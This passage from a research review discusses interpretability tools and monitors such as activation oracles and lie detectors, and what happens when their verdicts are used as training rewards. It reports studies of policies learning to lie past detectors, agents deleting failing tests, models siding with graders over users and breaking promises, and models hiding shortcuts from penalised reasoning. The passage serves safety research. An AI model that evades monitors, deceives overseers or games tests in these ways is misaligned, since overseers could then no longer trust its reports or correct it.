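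### Good reconstruction, false claims

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much a good reconstruction depends on specific claims. He took descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, changed one specific claim at a time to something false and rebuilt the activation. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. That is a lower bound, because the method often misses information that is really there. The descriptions scored well overall and still did so when paraphrased, so the reconstructions must have depended mostly on the general topic.

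Dingeto then trained small autoencoders on artificial text, where the correct contents of every activation were known. In all five runs with standard training, the two halves of the autoencoder developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could not use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of such codes in their much larger systems, so it is unclear how common they are in practice.

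Dingeto's solution is to train the subject model so that a simple classifier can always read certain facts from its activations. An auditor can then compare a description with the classifier's output. The developer has to cooperate, and someone has to choose the facts in advance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test, because a description can distinguish an activation from others and still be wrong about what the activation does. The paper contrasts reconstruction with an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

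### Better oracles, and when to believe them

Activation oracles have similar problems. In June 2026, *Building Better Activation Oracles* introduced AObench, a set of 11 tests designed to make text inversion less useful. One gives the oracle activations for the same words from different contexts and checks whether its answers change. Others test whether the oracle can tell that a model is about to revise its reasoning or is missing a crucial piece of information.

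The researchers raised the oracle's overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means chance. The largest single gain came from better training questions. The old ones were about instructions in a prompt. For the new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a record of the subject model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text, but plausibly answerable from its activations. The other gains came from using activations from several layers, training on text that the subject model wrote itself, and making the inserted activations stronger.

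The new oracle gave more specific answers, so at first it had more chances to be wrong. Over the remaining changes, its score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The researchers say it still hallucinates frequently, and that in many settings an overseer could learn the same things by reading the model's written reasoning. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks only matched linear probes, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of an activation's numbers. In an early trial, a model given the full text instead of the activations did about as well as an oracle, though the researchers did not consider that trial reliable enough to be strong evidence.

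The researchers also found a way to identify some of the reliable answers. The oracle named a secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. They then asked each question ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This left 19.4% of the questions, and the oracle was right on 94.3% of those. An auditor using this rule would get no answer to the rest.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared this approach with other measures of confidence, using four oracles on the same kind of task. Asking an oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle answered "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among 20 repeated answers was the most reliable measure.

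Giving the oracles a list of possible answers helped even more. When they scored 20 candidate words instead of writing one, accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and the most confident half of the answers was right at least 90% of the time. In free text, the oracles had often given a generic word such as "secret" or "password", even though they scored the right word highly when it was on a list. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list, and no examples for adjusting the confidence scores. In this situation, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using repeated answers to decide what to check first.

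### Blind spots from specialised training

Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal a fault they all share. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding a word, expecting each oracle to become an expert on the model it was trained on. They compared these oracles with one trained on the original model.

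The clearest case involved subjects that gave helpful hints about their secret word. The oracle trained on the original model named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a subject with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a subject with the same word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at naming "leaf" but better at naming most of the other words. When a subject had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, that oracle tended to find "moon" and miss "leaf".

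A linear probe could still find the missing word inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers made the word easier to recover. The oracle had apparently learned not to report something present in all of its training examples, perhaps because a constant signal never helped it tell one answer from another.

The experiment used five words and one model with eight billion weights, and the differences were smaller for subjects trained to refuse questions about their secret. But an auditor might well retrain an explainer on the model being investigated to make the explainer more accurate. If that model has a persistent hidden goal, retraining the explainer could hide the goal from the auditor. Keeping an explainer trained on an earlier version of the model would let the auditor compare it with the retrained one.

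## Using a helper's verdict as a training signal

A developer who trusts a helper's findings can use them in two ways. In an audit, the helper examines a finished model and people decide what to do about the results. In training, the helper's verdict becomes part of the reward, so the model learns to avoid whatever the helper flags.

An audit of the overnight repair agent might reveal that it deletes tests, but the agent would keep deleting them until someone acted. A training penalty for every deletion the helper flags could stop this without anyone reading the transcripts. But the agent would also avoid the penalty by deleting tests in ways the helper misses.

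### When breaking a rule pays

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a common kind of training in which an agent is rewarded for completing its task and penalised if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

Suppose the repair agent earns one point when all tests pass. Honest repairs succeed 40% of the time, so they earn 0.4 points on average. Deleting the failing test always makes the remaining tests pass, but the agent loses two points if the helper notices. If the helper notices with probability d, a deletion earns 1 − 2d points on average, which is more than an honest repair earns whenever d is below 30%.

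A helper that catches half of all deletions may still not be good enough. A deletion would then earn nothing on average, but there are many ways to delete a test. If the helper catches one of them only 10% of the time, that kind of deletion earns 0.8 points on average, and reinforcement learning will make it more common. The helper's recall then falls, although the helper hasn't changed.

Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying problem. Separate training in good behaviour may not remove it either, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to follow the rules only during it. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often agents find a helper's blind spots in real training.

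### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a method called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors). It is meant for preference training where cheap labellers sometimes believe lies and having experts check everything would cost too much.

Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one prompt, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that any incident occurred.

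The researchers first train the lie detector on a small share of the data, where they know which responses are lies. The detector is a linear probe. It takes the activation from the original model's middle layer at the end of the response and estimates the probability that the response is a lie. If that probability is above a threshold, the detector flags the response. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful responses.

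Responses that the detector flags go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheap labeller. The experiment simulates both labellers with fixed rewards: 2 for an unflagged lie, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a flagged lie. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rewards into choices, so an unflagged lie beats a truthful response 73% of the time, while a flagged lie does so only 12% of the time. The choices then train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, without further use of the detector.

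### When the method backfires

Under these rewards, the best strategy is still to tell lies that the detector misses. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. This is less than the reward for telling the truth whenever t is above one third. A policy trained with a detector that catches 60% of lies can therefore gain from lying only if it learns which lies the detector misses.

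With reinforcement learning, the policies did learn this. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, they gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, and nearly all of those answers got past the detector used in training. When it caught over 90%, the policies were mostly honest.

DPO kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. It trains on a fixed list of comparisons, so the policy never explores new lies that might get a high reward. Deception rose only gradually as the detector got weaker, roughly in line with how often the labellers chose lies.

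The strength of the KL penalty also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses. With the weakest penalty, every response followed the same stilted template, much like the over-optimised summaries that ended in "pls halp". The penalty made less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then had too few unflagged lies to learn from.

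### Larger models and unfamiliar data

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy ended up about equally far from its starting point.

When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. These figures count a lie as detected only if the detector's confidence exceeds 99.9%, so they may include some lies that the detector would have flagged during training. The trend was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies and uncertain below that. The researchers had the resources for only a few runs at the largest size.

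Larger models' activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, which helps the detector. But larger reward models can also learn the cheap labellers' preference for unflagged lies more accurately, which could have made deception worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the larger policies were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, which helped offset this. The improvement with size therefore comes partly from better detection and partly from a less deceptive starting point.

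A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, uses no experts after the detector's training and gives every flagged response a reward of −1. It did about as well as the full method, with 10% to 20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. However, it also punishes truthful responses that the detector flags by mistake. If the detector flags both responses to a prompt, they get the same reward, and the choice between them is random.

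False alarms were rare only when the detector's training data resembled the data it was used on. The table gives the share of truthful responses flagged by detectors that caught 90% of lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the policy | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, a dataset about lying under pressure | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | not reported |

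Experts would have to review 3,000 of every million truthful Llama responses with the first detector and 140,000 with the last. A detector trained on text that was on the right topic but came from other models flagged more than half of the truthful responses that an eight-billion-weight Llama had written, when the researchers set it to catch nearly all lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to improve the detector's training data before anything else.

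The study does not show that this kind of training needs a specialised detector. Every lie contradicted something in the prompt, and Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a monitor that only read the text would have done better than the probe, though they did not test one. A probe should be more useful when the text contains no evidence of the lie, but they have not tested that case either. They also paired every truthful response with a lie, which is rare in real comparisons, and left out models that reason before answering.

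### Siding with the grader

The policies in these experiments found the detector's blind spots by trial and error. A more capable model may also reason about what its grader checks. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to score well with its grader will behave identically to one that tries to do what its developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs about what a grader rewards and what users prefer, to measure which the models follow. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, stating that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second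 in 30%, the difference of 50 percentage points shows how far the model favours what the grader rewards over what users prefer.

Both parts of the design are necessary. If the documents had covered only the grader, the model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing and followed the grader to please users. If the researchers had put the preferences in the prompt, the model might have recognised that it was being tested. They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It worked well for two, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

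They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model in later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was strong on some sets and weak or uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why.

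In another experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task, because the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The first column shows results when the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the second when they described it as wanting the task finished. So at the late stage, the model mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. The 9% is encouraging in that such a model behaves honestly when it expects a grader to reward honesty. But if the model recognised an audit as a test of honesty, the audit would reveal little about what it does elsewhere.

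Training that rewards cheating strengthened the tendency to adopt the grader's preferred coding style. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flawed tests shifted towards that style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Models from other developers show something similar. *Why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek V4 Pro games a task depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability.

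The o3 results come mostly from programming tasks, in one training run without the safety training that released models receive. They still matter for helpers, because a helper acts as a grader when its verdict sets the reward. OpenAI also warns that, as training continues, models' reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in what they write.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well, and the reasoning became less informative. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model.

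During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. For a helper that caught exactly the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning, recall would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

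In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can teach shortcuts without a penalty. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

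### Audit only, hold some checks back, or repair the data

The most cautious position is to use helpers only for audits. The model then gets no reward for satisfying the helper, and its written reasoning and activations remain useful evidence. But developers rarely audit a model once and then stop. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, criticises running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide training. Any model released this way will pass most of the tests, so passing is weaker evidence that it is safe.

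Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose each unsafe version of a model has an independent 10% chance of passing an audit. If a developer audits ten unsafe versions and releases any that pass, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is 65%. Falling rates of misconduct are hard to interpret for the same reason. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. They may really cheat less, or training may have removed the signs testers look for.

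Cundy and Gleave favour a compromise in which developers train on some signals and hold others back to check whether the model has adapted. They recommend this only with a detector that catches over 90% of lies on relevant data, a strong KL penalty and a training method that limits exploration. Their results show how a held-back check could help. A weak detector still scored many of the lies it missed higher than truthful responses, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

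However, a held-back check has to differ in kind from the one used in training. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new probe on the finished policy's own activations, the rate of undetected deception stayed about the same. The new probe evidently missed much of the same deception. A probe and a general-purpose model that reads the transcript would probably share fewer mistakes. A held-back check also loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between training runs.

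The third position is to use the helper to find out why a model misbehaves and then fix the cause. Steinhardt doubts that rewarding and punishing outputs is the best way to align models in the long run, and sees more promise in understanding how training data leads to behaviour. In Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, descriptions of the model's activations led researchers to the mismatched training examples that caused its Russian replies.

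The helper might identify the training tasks in which the repair agent can get full marks by deleting a test. The developer could then have the grading program restore every deleted test before running the test suite. Deleting a test would no longer earn marks, whether or not the helper noticed, so the agent would gain nothing by hiding it.

This works only if people can find the cause and remove it. Deleting the training examples a helper flags is a weaker remedy, because the model still learns from the ones the helper misses. SOLiD also used its detector only to label data, and when the detector was weak, those labels were enough to teach the policy to lie undetected.
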